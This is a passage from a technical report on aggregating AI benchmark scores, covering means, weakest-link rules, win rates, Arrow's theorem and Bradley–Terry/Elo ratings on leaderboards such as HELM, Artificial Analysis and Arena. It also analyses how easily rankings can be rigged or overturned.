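Medians and trimmed means limit the effect of extreme values, but on raw scores they can compare models on different tasks. After dropping C's 90 on task 5, the trimmed mean compares A's scores on tasks 2, 3 and 4 with C's scores on the easier set of tasks 1, 2 and 3. The median compares A's score on task 3 with C's on task 2. An operator who wants to limit the effect of one unusual task has to put the tasks on a common scale first. After min–max rescaling, the medians are 100 for A, 50 for B and 0 for C.

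With the arithmetic mean, readers can trace a lead back to individual tasks by multiplying each task's score gap by the task's weight. The geometric mean suits tasks with different units, because multiplying every model's score on one task by the same number doesn't change the ratios between the models' averages. It rewards proportional gains, so going from 1% to 2% on a task counts as much as going from 40% to 80%. It also penalizes uneven results. Scores of 90 and 10 have a geometric mean of 30, compared with 50 for two scores of 50, and a single zero makes the average zero.

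### Ranking models by their weakest result

Gilda and Gilda argue that averages can hide a dangerous weakness. They imagine a model that scores 0.92 for reasoning, 0.95 for fluency, 0.88 for coherence and 0.41 for factual accuracy. Its mean score of 0.79 suggests a competent system, but a user can't rely on its facts. Under their weakest-link rule, the model's overall score is its lowest score, 0.41.

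They treat this as one end of a family of averages. The operator sorts a model's n scores from best to worst and gives the score in position i a weight wᵢ. A pessimism parameter describes how far the weights favor the bad results:

ρ = 1 − [(n − 1)w₁ + (n − 2)w₂ + … + wₙ₋₁] / (n − 1).

ρ is 0 when all the weight is on the best score and 1 when it is all on the worst. Equal weights, as in the arithmetic mean, give 0.5. In the example, weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 from best to worst give ρ = 0.67 and an overall score of 0.71. Gilda and Gilda want operators to declare their ρ, but that alone would not identify the rule, because the arithmetic mean, the median and the trimmed mean all have a ρ of 0.5.

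When the 22 models on HELM Capabilities were ranked by mean and by weakest link, the rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, was 0.87. Four of the top five models were the same, and the largest move was eight places. Under the weakest-link ranking, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from fifth to twelfth because it scored only 0.28 on Omni-MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. On HELM Lite, with 54 models and ten tests, the correlation was slightly higher (0.89), yet one model moved 21 places and the two top-five lists had no model in common. A high correlation over a long list is therefore weak evidence that the top models stay the same.

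Part of this disagreement comes from the tests' different scales. A model's lowest score usually came from a hard test such as Omni-MATH or, on HELM Lite, from a translation test scored by BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference translation. Good translations often score far below 1 on BLEU because a sentence has many valid translations. A low BLEU score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that translation is the model's weakest skill. The weakest-link rule can rank models mostly by whichever test produces the lowest scores.

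Gilda and Gilda recommend the rule for cases where one failure undermines the value of everything else, as when a fluent answer gets its facts wrong. They would combine results differently where failures are independent, as with performance in English and Spanish. By that standard, the rule fits a safety check better than it fits most of HELM, where a model that fails at competition mathematics may still answer science questions well.

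### Filling in missing scores

Many leaderboards have missing scores, often because developers published results on different tests. The simplest response is to average whatever scores each model has. If B's developer leaves out task 5, B's average rises from 60 to 65 and passes A's 61, although A beats B on every task they share. Replacing the missing score with the other models' average on task 5, which is 65.5, also leaves B at about 65.

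There's AI For That's *AI model leaderboard* ranked Grok 3 Think second with an average of 85.8 from three tests, just above GPT 5.1 with 85.5 from four. GPT 5.1 scored higher on both tests the models shared, GPQA Diamond and the mathematics exam AIME 2025. Its average was lower because it also included 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, for which Grok 3 Think had no score.

Comparing models only on the tests they share would put GPT 5.1 ahead by 91 to 89. This works for two models, but the top five on this leaderboard had only GPQA Diamond in common. Counting missing scores as zero would give GPT 5.1 a lead of more than ten points, mostly because it had one more result.

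Counting a missing score as zero is reasonable when it means the model failed. Artificial Analysis gives zero to AutomationBench-AA tasks that end in an error. When a developer's service fails to respond, Artificial Analysis retries up to 30 times and reviews the questions that still fail, since an outage is little evidence of a model's ability. Operators can also estimate missing scores from a model's other results, as some methods in "Ability scales fitted to test results, and gaps stated in months" do. The estimate is least reliable for a model like C, whose scores on tasks 1 to 4 don't predict its 90 on task 5.

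### Weights and revisions in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

In the current Intelligence Index, AA-Briefcase, AA-Omniscience, Terminal-Bench-Science and the programming test FrontierCode 2.0 count for 15% each. Terminal-Bench 4.0, CritPt and HLE-Diamond count for 10% each, and AutomationBench-AA and GDP.pdf count for 5% each. The same total can come from very different sets of scores. In Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*, Mistral Large 4's overall score of 26.0 combines 40.6 in knowledge work, 31.7 in general knowledge, 18.9 in coding and 13.0 in science.

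Artificial Analysis revises the index often. Version 4.0 appeared in January 2026, and the company's *All evaluations* lists version 5.0.2. It drops tests that leading models have nearly mastered and adds harder ones that it considers closer to real work. It has also increased the share of private tests, which developers can't easily train for.

Scores from different versions of the index are not comparable. Claude Opus 5 led the index in August with 63, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), but scored 51 under September's version 4.3. Revisions can also change the gaps between models. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) recorded 60.2 for GPT-5.5 and 54.7 for MiniMax M3 on 7 June, a gap of 5.5 points. Later that month, Artificial Analysis (2026) published version 4.1, which replaced or upgraded several tests and gave more weight to multi-step work with tools. The two models' scores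 became 55 and 44, doubling the gap to 11 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had been three points behind MiniMax M3, was now level with it.

The lead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, grew in the same way. Artificial Analysis initially said the two models performed similarly on the index, in an assessment that OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reproduced. Astra led by four points under version 4.2, which Artificial Analysis (2026) announced on 4 September, and by six points under version 4.3. Some commenters suspected that the company had changed the index to match users' impressions of Astra. The company said it had been preparing the changes for months and had held them back to keep the index stable during major launches.

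The component results in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) are enough to trace most of the six points. Each contribution below is the lead multiplied by its version 4.3 weight, assuming the current conversion for AA-Briefcase ratings.

| Component | Weight | Astra's lead over Sol | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, avoiding hallucination | 5% | 41 points | 2.1 |
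| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 19 points | 1.9 |
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | about 90 rating points | 0.7 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | about 8.5 points | 0.4 |
| GDP.pdf | 10% | 4 points | 0.4 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 10% | 4 points | 0.4 |

These contributions add up to 5.9 points, so the remaining tests must roughly cancel out. Those remaining tests include GDPval-AA, another test of professional work, on which Astra did worse than Sol. Two components with 15% of the weight supplied about four of the six points. The largest contribution came from Astra giving fewer wrong answers when it did not know the right one, which matters much more to someone looking up facts than to a programmer whose tests catch mistakes.

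A three-point lead on the index could come from a three-point lead on every component, a 30-point lead on Terminal-Bench 4.0 alone or a 400-point rating lead on AA-Briefcase alone. Models with the same index score can also differ widely. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 53 under version 4.3, but Artificial Analysis found Astra seven points ahead on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Fable 5.1 ahead on AA-Briefcase. Astra also cost less than half as much per task, but the index does not include cost.

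In July, the index's top three models, each from a different company, were within three points of each other, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). Journalists often report a model's rank without its score, as when Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) described Google's best model as tenth. Google has also used the index in its marketing. A slide that the software developer Simon Willison described on his weblog lists index scores as "quality", with 61 for Gemini 4 Neon and 60 for Gemini 4 Carbon, but recommends Carbon for the hardest long projects.

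## Win rates and other rules that count rankings

In the example table, C has the highest average because it leads A by 49 points on task 5. Rules that count rankings give that lead no more weight than one of A's narrow wins.

### Three ways to count the same rankings

A's mean win rate is 90%, because it wins nine of its ten comparisons, beating both B and C on tasks 1 to 4 and only B on task 5. Average rank is the mean of a model's positions across the tasks, so lower is better. With m models, the Borda count gives m − 1 points for first place on a task, m − 2 for second, and none for last.

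| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean win rate | 90% | 40% | 20% |
| Average rank | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Borda count | 9 | 4 | 2 |

The three rules always agree on the order if every model takes every task and there are no ties. A model in position r on a task beats m − r others, so its Borda points equal its wins, and

mean win rate = (m − average rank) / (m − 1).

A model that skips a task loses the Borda points it could have earned there, but its average rank and win rate may not get worse. Counting each tie as half a win keeps the rules in agreement, but Zhang and Hardt count a tie as no win, and Gordienko and colleagues, in their study of rigging, count it as a full win. Both also divide by m instead of m − 1. That change alone would shrink A's lead over B from 50 points to 33, so win rates from two leaderboards are comparable only if both use the same conventions.

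### How a one-point lead becomes 50 points

A scores one point more than B on every task, and a win by one point counts the same as a win by 60. The size of A's lead in win rate therefore depends on the other models. When A beats B on every task,

lead in win rate = (1 + b) / (m − 1),

where b is the average number of models that place between A and B. C never places between them, so A's lead is 1/2, or 50 points. Changing the list changes the lead, although A's average score stays one point above B's throughout.

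| Models on the list | A's lead over B in win rate |
|---|---|
| A and B | 100 points |
| A, B and C | 50 points |
| A, B, C and ten models that score below B on every task | 8 points |
| A, B, C and ten models that score between A and B on every task | 92 points |

When many models have similar scores, a small improvement can raise a model's win rate a lot because it moves the model past many others. Where scores are far apart, even a large improvement may not change the win rate at all.

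Small changes in a score matter for the same reason. If B scored 82 instead of 80 on task 1, it would overtake A there. A's lead in win rate would drop from 50 points to 30, while its lead in average score would drop from 1.0 to 0.6.

### Arrow's theorem and the effect of a fourth model

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting system can have a short list of desirable properties all at once. Zhang and Hardt restate the theorem for benchmarks with at least three models and three tasks. It says that no ordinal rule can meet these four conditions:

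- No single task dictates the overall order regardless of the other tasks.
- A model that beats another on every task ranks above it overall.
- The overall order of two models depends only on how each task orders those two. Arrow called this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- The rule produces an overall ranking for every possible combination of task rankings.

Mean win rate fails the third condition. Zhang and Hardt show this by adding a fourth model to a comparison of three models on nine tasks. The table lists the models from best to worst.

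| Number of tasks | Order with three models | Order with four models |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

With three models on the list, models 1 and 2 tie for first place with 10 wins each out of 18, and model 3 has seven. Model 2 beats the newcomer on all nine tasks, which brings it to 19 wins out of 27. Model 1 beats it on only six and finishes with 16. Model 2 now leads alone, although no task has changed its order of the first three models. (Zhang and Hardt print model 1's new win rate as 17/36. Their own rankings give 16/36, which leaves the order the same.)

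An operator could instead compare models two at a time and rank the one that wins more tasks higher. Under this rule, called pairwise majority, a third model can't affect the result of a comparison. But in the nine-task example, model 1 beats model 2 on six tasks, model 2 beats model 3 on seven, and model 3 beats model 1 on five. These majorities form a cycle, so the rule produces no ranking and fails the fourth condition.

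Researchers have proposed many other ordinal rules. Kemeny consensus picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest comparisons on individual tasks. For the first three models, it gives the order 1, 2, 3, which contradicts 10 of the 27 comparisons. Vote'n'Rank, a framework that Rofin and colleagues published in 2023, offers eight procedures from voting theory. Arrow's theorem applies to any ordinal rule, so switching rules only changes which of its conditions fails.

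The theorem does not cover cardinal rules, such as a plain average of raw scores. Averaging also fails the third condition, because a change in the size of a gap can reverse the overall order of two models even if their order on every task stays the same. But adding a model can't change the order of the others, since each model's average depends only on its own results. To use an average, the operator has to assume that a point is worth the same on every task.

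### How far rankings move on real benchmarks

Arrow's theorem shows that some tables cause trouble but not how often real ones do. Zhang and Hardt measured this on 18 benchmarks, seven cardinal and eleven ordinal. Their measure of diversity describes how much the tasks disagree about the order of the models:

diversity = 1 − 12S / (n²(m³ − m)),

where n is the number of tasks and m the number of models. To find S, one adds up each model's ranks over all tasks, takes the difference between each total and the average total, squares the differences and sums them. Diversity is 0 when all tasks rank the models identically and close to 1 when the rankings look random. In the example table the rank totals are 6, 11 and 13, so S is 26 and diversity is 0.48. Without task 5 it would be 0.

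Their measure of sensitivity is how far the overall ranking can move after a change that doesn't affect the models' order on any task. For ordinal benchmarks, they ranked the top fifth of the models by win rate, then searched the other four fifths for the set of models that would change that ranking most when added. On more than half of the eleven benchmarks, some model moved at least half the maximum possible distance. Half the maximum would be six places among the top 13 models on HELM's accuracy board, but two places on the boards of HEIM, HELM's counterpart for image generators, where the top fifth is about five models.

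For cardinal benchmarks, Zhang and Hardt replaced some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This brings the models' expected scores on the task closer together without changing their order, which has the same effect as giving the task less weight. In the example table, randomizing more than 84% of the answers on task 5 would put A ahead of C on average score. Zhang and Hardt searched for the share of answers to randomize on each task that would change the ranking most.

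| Benchmark | Models | Diversity | Pairs of models that swapped order | Largest move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 28 | 0.13 | 12% | 9 places |
| GLUE | 87 | 0.16 | 11% | 62 places |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 100 | 0.82 | 54% | 85 places |

Diversity and the share of swapped pairs had a correlation of 0.96 across the cardinal benchmarks and 0.61 across the ordinal ones. GLUE's tasks mostly agree and its average disturbance is low, but one model could still move 62 places.

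These figures are the worst cases a deliberate search found. The cardinal search could randomize about 99% of a task's answers, which almost removes the task from the benchmark. When Zhang and Hardt required at least half of each task's answers to stay intact, the largest move on the Open LLM Leaderboard was smaller but still large, at about 45 places. The study doesn't show whether win rates or averages are more stable, because it tested win rates by adding models and averages by adding noise.

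### HELM's experience with win rates

Liang, Mai and colleagues introduced *HELM Lite*, a smaller version of the HELM benchmark, in December 2023. They used mean win rate while acknowledging its main drawback, that a win rate has no meaning in isolation because it depends on the full set of models. They still preferred it to an average because a win means the same thing whichever metric a test uses.

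Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues showed in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* (2023) that including a weak model in a leaderboard can change which model ranks first. They examined 37 models on the original HELM, which combined 16 sets of tests. The top two, OpenAI's davinci2 and Cohere XXL, swapped places depending on whether the much weaker Cohere Medium was included.

Perlitz and colleagues argue that such swaps are to be expected. Developers often release one model in several sizes, which tend to share strengths and weaknesses. The largest version usually beats the smaller ones on every test, while a rival model beats them only on some. Each smaller version therefore adds more wins to the largest version's total than to the rival's. Model 4 helps model 2 in this way in the nine-task example.

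A developer could exploit this by submitting slightly worse copies of its model. Suppose C's developer adds copies that score one point below C on every task. Each copy gives C five more wins but gives A only four, because the copies beat A on task 5. With seven copies, A and C tie, and with eight, C leads by 84% to 82%. C moves from last place to first with no change in its own answers. Perlitz and colleagues did not expect anyone to do this on purpose, but they wanted a benchmark on which a model can rise only by getting better results.

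HELM's more recent boards average the scores instead. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) puts the results of five safety tests on a scale from 0 to 1 and takes the mean. HELM Capabilities adopted mean scores in March 2025, partly because win rates depend on which models are compared. Stanford CRFM (2025), the research center that runs HELM, also reported mean scores for its Long Context board in September and its Arabic board in December.

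The Long Context results show how much the choice can matter. The center tested models on five tasks with very long inputs and published the full table of 11 models, so anyone can calculate the win rates. The win rates below count a tie as half a win.

| Model | Mean score | Place by mean | Mean win rate | Place by win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8 | 1 | 92% | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 53.0 | 2 | 65% | 5 |
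| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52.7 | 3 | 70% | 3 |
| Palmyra X5 | 52.5 | 4 | 67% | 4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 51.9 | 5 | 72% | 2 |

GPT-4.1 leads clearly under both rules, but GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 4 Maverick swap second and fifth place. GPT-4.1 mini scored 9 points higher than Llama 4 Maverick on HotPotQA, a set of questions whose answers draw on several documents, and two other models scored between them. Llama 4 Maverick scored 7 points higher than GPT-4.1 mini on questions about novels, but four other models scored between them, so its smaller lead produced a larger gain in win rate.

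Llama 4 Maverick's narrow lead over Gemini 2.0 Flash comes entirely from how the two compare with a third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Maverick beats Flash Lite on all five tasks, while Flash loses to it on one, summarizing novels. Without Flash Lite on the list, Maverick and Flash would tie. Here, including a weaker model from the same family hurts the larger model's position relative to Maverick instead of helping it.

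HELM's averages still have the problem that led it to use win rates. On the Long Context board, the summarizing task uses ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference text, and all 11 models score between 11 and 18. Their scores on HotPotQA range from 35 to 70. The average weights the two tasks equally, but HotPotQA has far more influence on the models' order because its scores vary more. Under win rates, the two tasks have the same influence.

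### Training on the test

Rules that count rankings also limit what a model can gain from any one task. With T tasks, a model can't add more than 1/T to its win rate by improving on one of them, however large the improvement. Gordienko and colleagues examined whether this makes a leaderboard harder to rig by training a model on the test items. For each model on two real leaderboards, they calculated the fewest tasks its developer would have to train it on to bring it to first place.

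In the example table, B's average of 60 is 9.2 points behind C's. If B's developer trains it to a perfect score on task 5, B's average rises to 72 and it takes first place. When models are ranked by win rate, perfect scores on tasks 5 and 1 would only tie B with A at 70%, and B would have to improve on a third task to lead alone.

The real leaderboards were BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks with results for 4,507 models, and MMLU, which has 57 subjects, with results for 22 models. The figures are medians over all the models.

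| Rule | Tasks needed on BIG-Bench Hard (of 24) | Subjects needed on MMLU (of 57) |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 13 | 16 |
| Median score | 12 | 23 |
| Pairwise majority | 12 | 29 |
| Mean win rate | 22 | 44.5 |

Gordienko and colleagues also proved that finding the cheapest set of tasks to train on is NP-hard under mean win rate, which means no known method solves every large case quickly. This offers little protection in practice, because they found exact answers for both leaderboards with standard optimization software.

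Their calculation assumes that training on a task raises the model's score on that task to 100% and never lowers its scores on other tasks. They acknowledge that this is generous to the developer, because leaked data may help only partly and can damage other abilities. The assumption probably makes averages look easier to rig than they are, because every extra point up to 100% raises an average, while a win rate stops rising once the model has passed every rival on the task.

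The medians also describe a typical model, which is far from the top of a list of 4,507. A developer has more reason to cheat with a model that is already close to first place. On BIG-Bench Hard, training on five tasks or fewer would bring 0.98% of models to first place under the average, 0.49% under mean win rate and 0.33% under pairwise majority. By this measure, mean win rate is still about twice as hard to rig as the average, but pairwise majority is now harder. On MMLU, five subjects would be enough for three of the 22 models under the average. Under mean win rate, they would be enough only for the current leader, which needs no extra training.

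The study keeps the list of models fixed, so it does not test the weakness that Perlitz and colleagues found. Mean win rate is hard to rig by training on the test, but submitting extra models can rig it easily. An operator who chooses which models to test can refuse near-copies, but can rarely see what a developer used for training. A leaderboard that accepts uploads from anyone is vulnerable to both kinds of rigging.

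### When a majority vote gives a coherent ranking

Arrow's fourth condition requires a rule to work for every possible combination of rankings, but real results may never produce the combinations that cause problems. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko and colleagues look for patterns in the rankings that allow pairwise majority to produce an overall ranking while meeting the other conditions. They combine metrics within one task instead of combining tasks, so the ranking by each metric, such as accuracy, speed or brevity, counts as one vote.

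Circles occur on MMLU's formal logic questions, where GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on speed and brevity. A search across models and metrics found circles like this in 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects.

Any one of three patterns is enough to prevent them. The first two also require an odd number of metrics.

- The models can be arranged along a line so that each metric has one favorite and likes models less the further they are from it in either direction. If the line runs from small models to large ones, speed might favor one end and accuracy a point near the other.
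- Any set of three or more models can be divided into two groups so that each metric places one whole group above the other. This can happen when some models are worse than the rest on everything.
- The metrics almost agree, with any two of them ordering at most one pair of models differently.

The same test works when each task's ranking of the models counts as a vote. The example table fits the first pattern with the models in the order B, A, C. A, in the middle, ranks first on tasks 1 to 4, and on task 5 C ranks first and B last. Pairwise majority then ranks A first, B second and C third, and no new model could change the order of those three. The nine-task example does not fit, because each of the three models comes last on some tasks, so none can be in the middle.

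Gordienko and colleagues checked 3,486 combinations of models and metrics on MMLU. In 46.5% of them, at least one pattern held on all 57 subjects. The patterns guarantee that majority voting will produce a coherent ranking, but they aren't required, so voting succeeded more often than that. It produced a coherent ranking in 94% of the individual cases, compared with 67% for random rankings. The rate was 100% with three measures of accuracy and 81% with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency.

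Most of these combinations had only three to five models, and larger sets of models fitted the patterns less often. The patterns were also much rarer on OpenML, a public collection of machine learning datasets, where only four of 80 datasets fitted one. Majority voting still gave a full ranking on 40 of the 80. On another 21, one model beat every other, but the models below it had no complete order. For the remaining 19, Gordienko and colleagues suggest reporting the smallest group of models whose members all beat every model outside it. This gave a shorter list of candidates on 18 of them.

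Leaderboards that combine tasks have many more voters, so there are more chances for tasks to rank the models differently. Even so, the rigging study found that on both BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU, one model beat each of the others on a majority of tasks. Each leaderboard's operators could have named that model the winner, and no new entry could have displaced it without beating it on a majority of tasks.

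## Elo and Bradley–Terry ratings from head-to-head comparisons

Rules that count rankings work best when every model is tested on every task. That is impractical on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), where 427 models form about 91,000 pairs, each vote compares only one pair, and many older models were gone before newer ones were added. Elo and Bradley–Terry ratings estimate each model's strength from the comparisons that took place, and they express a lead as odds of winning.

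### From odds to rating points

If p is a model's chance of winning, the Bradley–Terry model sets its odds, p / (1 − p), equal to the ratio of the two models' strengths. A rating puts strength s on a logarithmic scale, R = 400 × log₁₀(s), so a model with ten times the strength has 400 more points. Subtracting one rating from the other gives the lead:

d = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p)).

| Win rate | Lead in points | Points gained from one more win in a hundred |
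|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 7 |
| 51% | 7 | 7 |
| 55% | 35 | 7 |
| 64% | 100 | 8 |
| 76% | 200 | 10 |
| 90% | 382 | 20 |
| 98% | 676 | 122 |
| 99% | 798 | no limit |

Raising a model's win rate against an opponent from 50% to 51% adds 7 points to the rating gap, while raising it from 98% to 99% adds about 120, because it halves the number of losses. This also makes large leads hard to measure. If one model wins nearly all of 100 matches, a single upset can change the estimated gap by more than 100 points.

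### Fitting ratings to results

Elo's original method updates two ratings after every match. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, give the rule:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result).

The result is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. The operator chooses the step size K. If K is 32, a model gains 16 points for beating a model with the same rating and about 3 for beating one rated 400 points lower. The final ratings depend on K and on the order of the matches.

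A Bradley–Terry fit uses all the results at once, so their order doesn't matter. It finds the ratings that make the observed results most likely. With those ratings, each model's expected number of wins equals its actual number.

If each task in the earlier table counts as one match between each pair of models, A has nine wins, B has four and C has two. The fit places A 329 points above B, and B 122 points above C.

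| Pair | Actual wins | Rating lead | Wins the ratings predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 5 of 5 | 329 | 4.35 of 5 |
| A against C | 4 of 5 | 451 | 4.65 of 5 |
| B against C | 4 of 5 | 122 | 3.35 of 5 |

The predictions match each model's total but not the results for individual pairs. A lost once to C and never to B, yet C's rating is lower than B's, which implies that C is the easier opponent for A, because C also lost to B.

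A's lead over B is finite only because C beat A on task 5. If A and B were the only models, A would be unbeaten, and a larger lead would always fit the results better, so the fit would have no solution. Software might still print a number, but it would depend on a setting such as a penalty on extreme ratings.

When every model meets every other equally often, ratings always rank the models in the same order as their win rates. This is because the higher-rated of two models has a better chance against every opponent they share and is also the favorite when the two meet. It therefore has more expected wins, which equal actual wins in a Bradley–Terry fit. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) point out that the two orders match in *fev-bench*, their benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, and they report win rates because those are simpler.

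With complete data, ratings put models in the same order as win rates do. They add only the spacing between models, which doesn't reflect how narrow each win was. In the main fev-bench results for probabilistic forecasts, which cover twelve models, TabPFN-TS ranks sixth by win rate, so Bradley–Terry ratings would also place it below the same five models. It ranks fourth by skill score, which measures how much a model reduces forecasting error compared with a simple baseline.

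### How a consistent judge widens the gap

The size of a rating lead depends on the judge as well as the models. Suppose one answer is better than another by 0.1 on some quality scale, and the judge perceives each answer with an independent random error of standard deviation s. If the errors follow a bell curve, the judge prefers the better answer with probability

p = Φ(0.1 / (s√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The √2 is there because both answers carry an error.

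| Error per answer (s) | Better answer wins | Rating lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | about 20 points |
| 0.5 | 56% | about 40 points |
| 0.1 | 76% | about 200 points |
| 0.05 | 92% | about 430 points |

The difference in quality is the same in every row. Two leaderboards that both report Elo points may therefore not be comparable if one uses experts with a shared checklist and the other uses a crowd with mixed tastes. In the example of A, B and C, the "judge" compares percentages exactly, so A beats B by one point in every match.

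A judge can be consistent and still judge quality poorly. If a judge always preferred the longer answer, a model whose answers were always one sentence longer than its opponent's would win every comparison and have an unlimited rating lead.

In July 2026 Arena began ranking models with reward models, which are AI systems trained on its users' votes to predict what people prefer, according to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026). The effect on the gaps depends on how an operator uses these predictions. Suppose a reward model predicts that 53% of people would prefer one model's answers to another's, which corresponds to a lead of about 20 points. If the operator counts every comparison as a win for the preferred model, the lead becomes very large, but if the operator uses the 53% itself, the lead stays at about 20 points.

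### Percentages of a rating

On 22 November, Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's text ranking with 1,527 points, and the model in fifteenth place had 1,493. With a 34-point lead, Gemini 4 Carbon should win about 55% of comparisons between the two. Its rating was also 2.3% higher, but that percentage has no meaning because it depends on how Arena scales the ratings. Arena multiplies the fitted coefficients by 400 and adds 1,000, which it calls "purely cosmetic". Without the added 1,000, the same 34-point gap would be 6.9%.

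Stanford University's AI Index stated Arena rating gaps as percentages in 2025. It reported that the gap between the first and tenth models had fallen from 11.9% to 5.4% in a year, and that the top two were 0.7% apart. Leading models were rated around 1,400 at the time, so 5.4% was about 70 points, or a 60% win rate for the higher-rated model, and 0.7% was about 10 points, or a 51% win rate. The gap had narrowed in points too, but a reader could easily mistake 5.4% for a difference in ability or test scores.

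### How Arena turns votes into ranks

According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count toward the ranking. Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to these votes. The code, which the company published when it was called LMArena, also adjusts the weights for models with few votes and calculates a confidence interval for each rating.

The fit can include more than the two models' strengths. Since May 2026 Arena has counted votes from ordinary chats, after an experiment that turned 10% of them into contests between two randomly chosen models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes two biases in these votes. Voters favored the reply on the left, and they favored models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena therefore fits

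log-odds of winning = difference in strength + position effect + same-company effect,

so that wins due to either bias don't raise a model's rating. Arena uses the same approach to adjust for the style of the replies.

The leads at the top of the November text ranking were small. The win rates below use the chess convention that a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds. Some descriptions of Arena's formula use natural logarithms instead. Taken literally, a 400-point lead would then mean odds of only 2.7 to 1, and these win rates would be even closer to 50%.

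| Place | Model | Rating | Leader's expected win rate against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,527 | – |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1,520 | 51% |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | 1,512 | 52% |
| 4 | Muse Wonder | 1,512 | 52% |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,507 | 53% |
| 15 | Muse Spark 1.2 | 1,493 | 55% |

In a version of the ranking from 18 November, the model in 200th place was only 152 points behind the leader, so it should win about 29% of their comparisons.

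Arena gives each model a unique place based on its rating, along with a rank interval. The best place in the interval is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above the model's own. The worst place is one plus the number of other models whose confidence intervals reach above the bottom of the model's own. Arena treats two models as tied if their rank intervals overlap. On 18 November, the rank intervals were first to third for the top two models and first to eighth for the third, so all three were tied for the lead.

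The leader on that date had 4,273 votes and a margin of error of 10 points, while the runner-up had 20,779 votes and a margin of 5. New models often have few votes. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a university study that found Bradley–Terry rankings were accurate only when models had similar numbers of comparisons, and that a newer model could look stronger than it was. Glicko, a rating system used in e-sports, was the most consistent when those numbers were uneven. Arena's reweighting addresses the same problem, but it doesn't add votes for models that have few.

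### What a draw means

Arena counts a tie as half a win for each model, which brings their ratings closer together. Suppose one model wins 40% of its comparisons with another, loses 20% and ties the rest. Counting ties as half wins gives it a 60% win rate and a 70-point lead. If the operator drops the ties, the win rate rises to 67% and the lead to 120 points.

Arena also publishes a version of the ranking without ties, which shows the same effect. The gap between first and 200th place grows from 152 points to 205, while the leader's margin over second place barely changes, falling from four points to three.

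Counting a tie as half a win treats it as evidence that the two models are equally strong. Tang and colleagues tested this assumption on three sets of Arena votes, in which 30–40% of the results were draws. They went through the votes in order and predicted each result, including draws, from the ratings so far. When they stopped updating the ratings after draws, accuracy rose by 0.5% to 3% in relative terms under all four rating systems they tried. Leaving out the same number of votes at random made no difference, so having less data can't explain the improvement.

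Draws depended more on the prompt than on the models. They were 37% more likely on the prompts GPT-4.1 rated easiest and 35% more likely on those it rated most objective. Models with similar ratings were hardly more likely to draw than models further apart. If two models correctly name the capital of France, the draw provides little evidence about which is better at programming.

This is a reason to leave draws out when estimating which model is stronger, although the gain in accuracy was small. But if users see no difference between a cheap model and an expensive one 40% of the time, that matters a great deal to someone choosing between them. An operator can fit ratings to the decisive votes and report the share of draws separately.

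### When two votes decide first place

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, searched for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the ratings to check the result. In an older set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two votes (0.003%) moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first, ahead of another version of GPT-4.

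Both removed votes were losses to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. In a Bradley–Terry fit, a vote pulls on the ratings in proportion to the difference between the result and the predicted probability. If a model with a 90% chance of winning loses, the difference is 0.9, compared with 0.5 for a loss to an equal. A mistaken vote therefore distorts the ratings most when it goes against a strong favorite.

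| Votes or matches | Removed to change the leader | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Arena, images | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Arena, web development | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Rankings from MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, were much more robust than Arena's. Professional basketball rankings were almost as fragile as Arena's, so the problem isn't specific to AI. It arises whenever two competitors are nearly tied in a large set of results.

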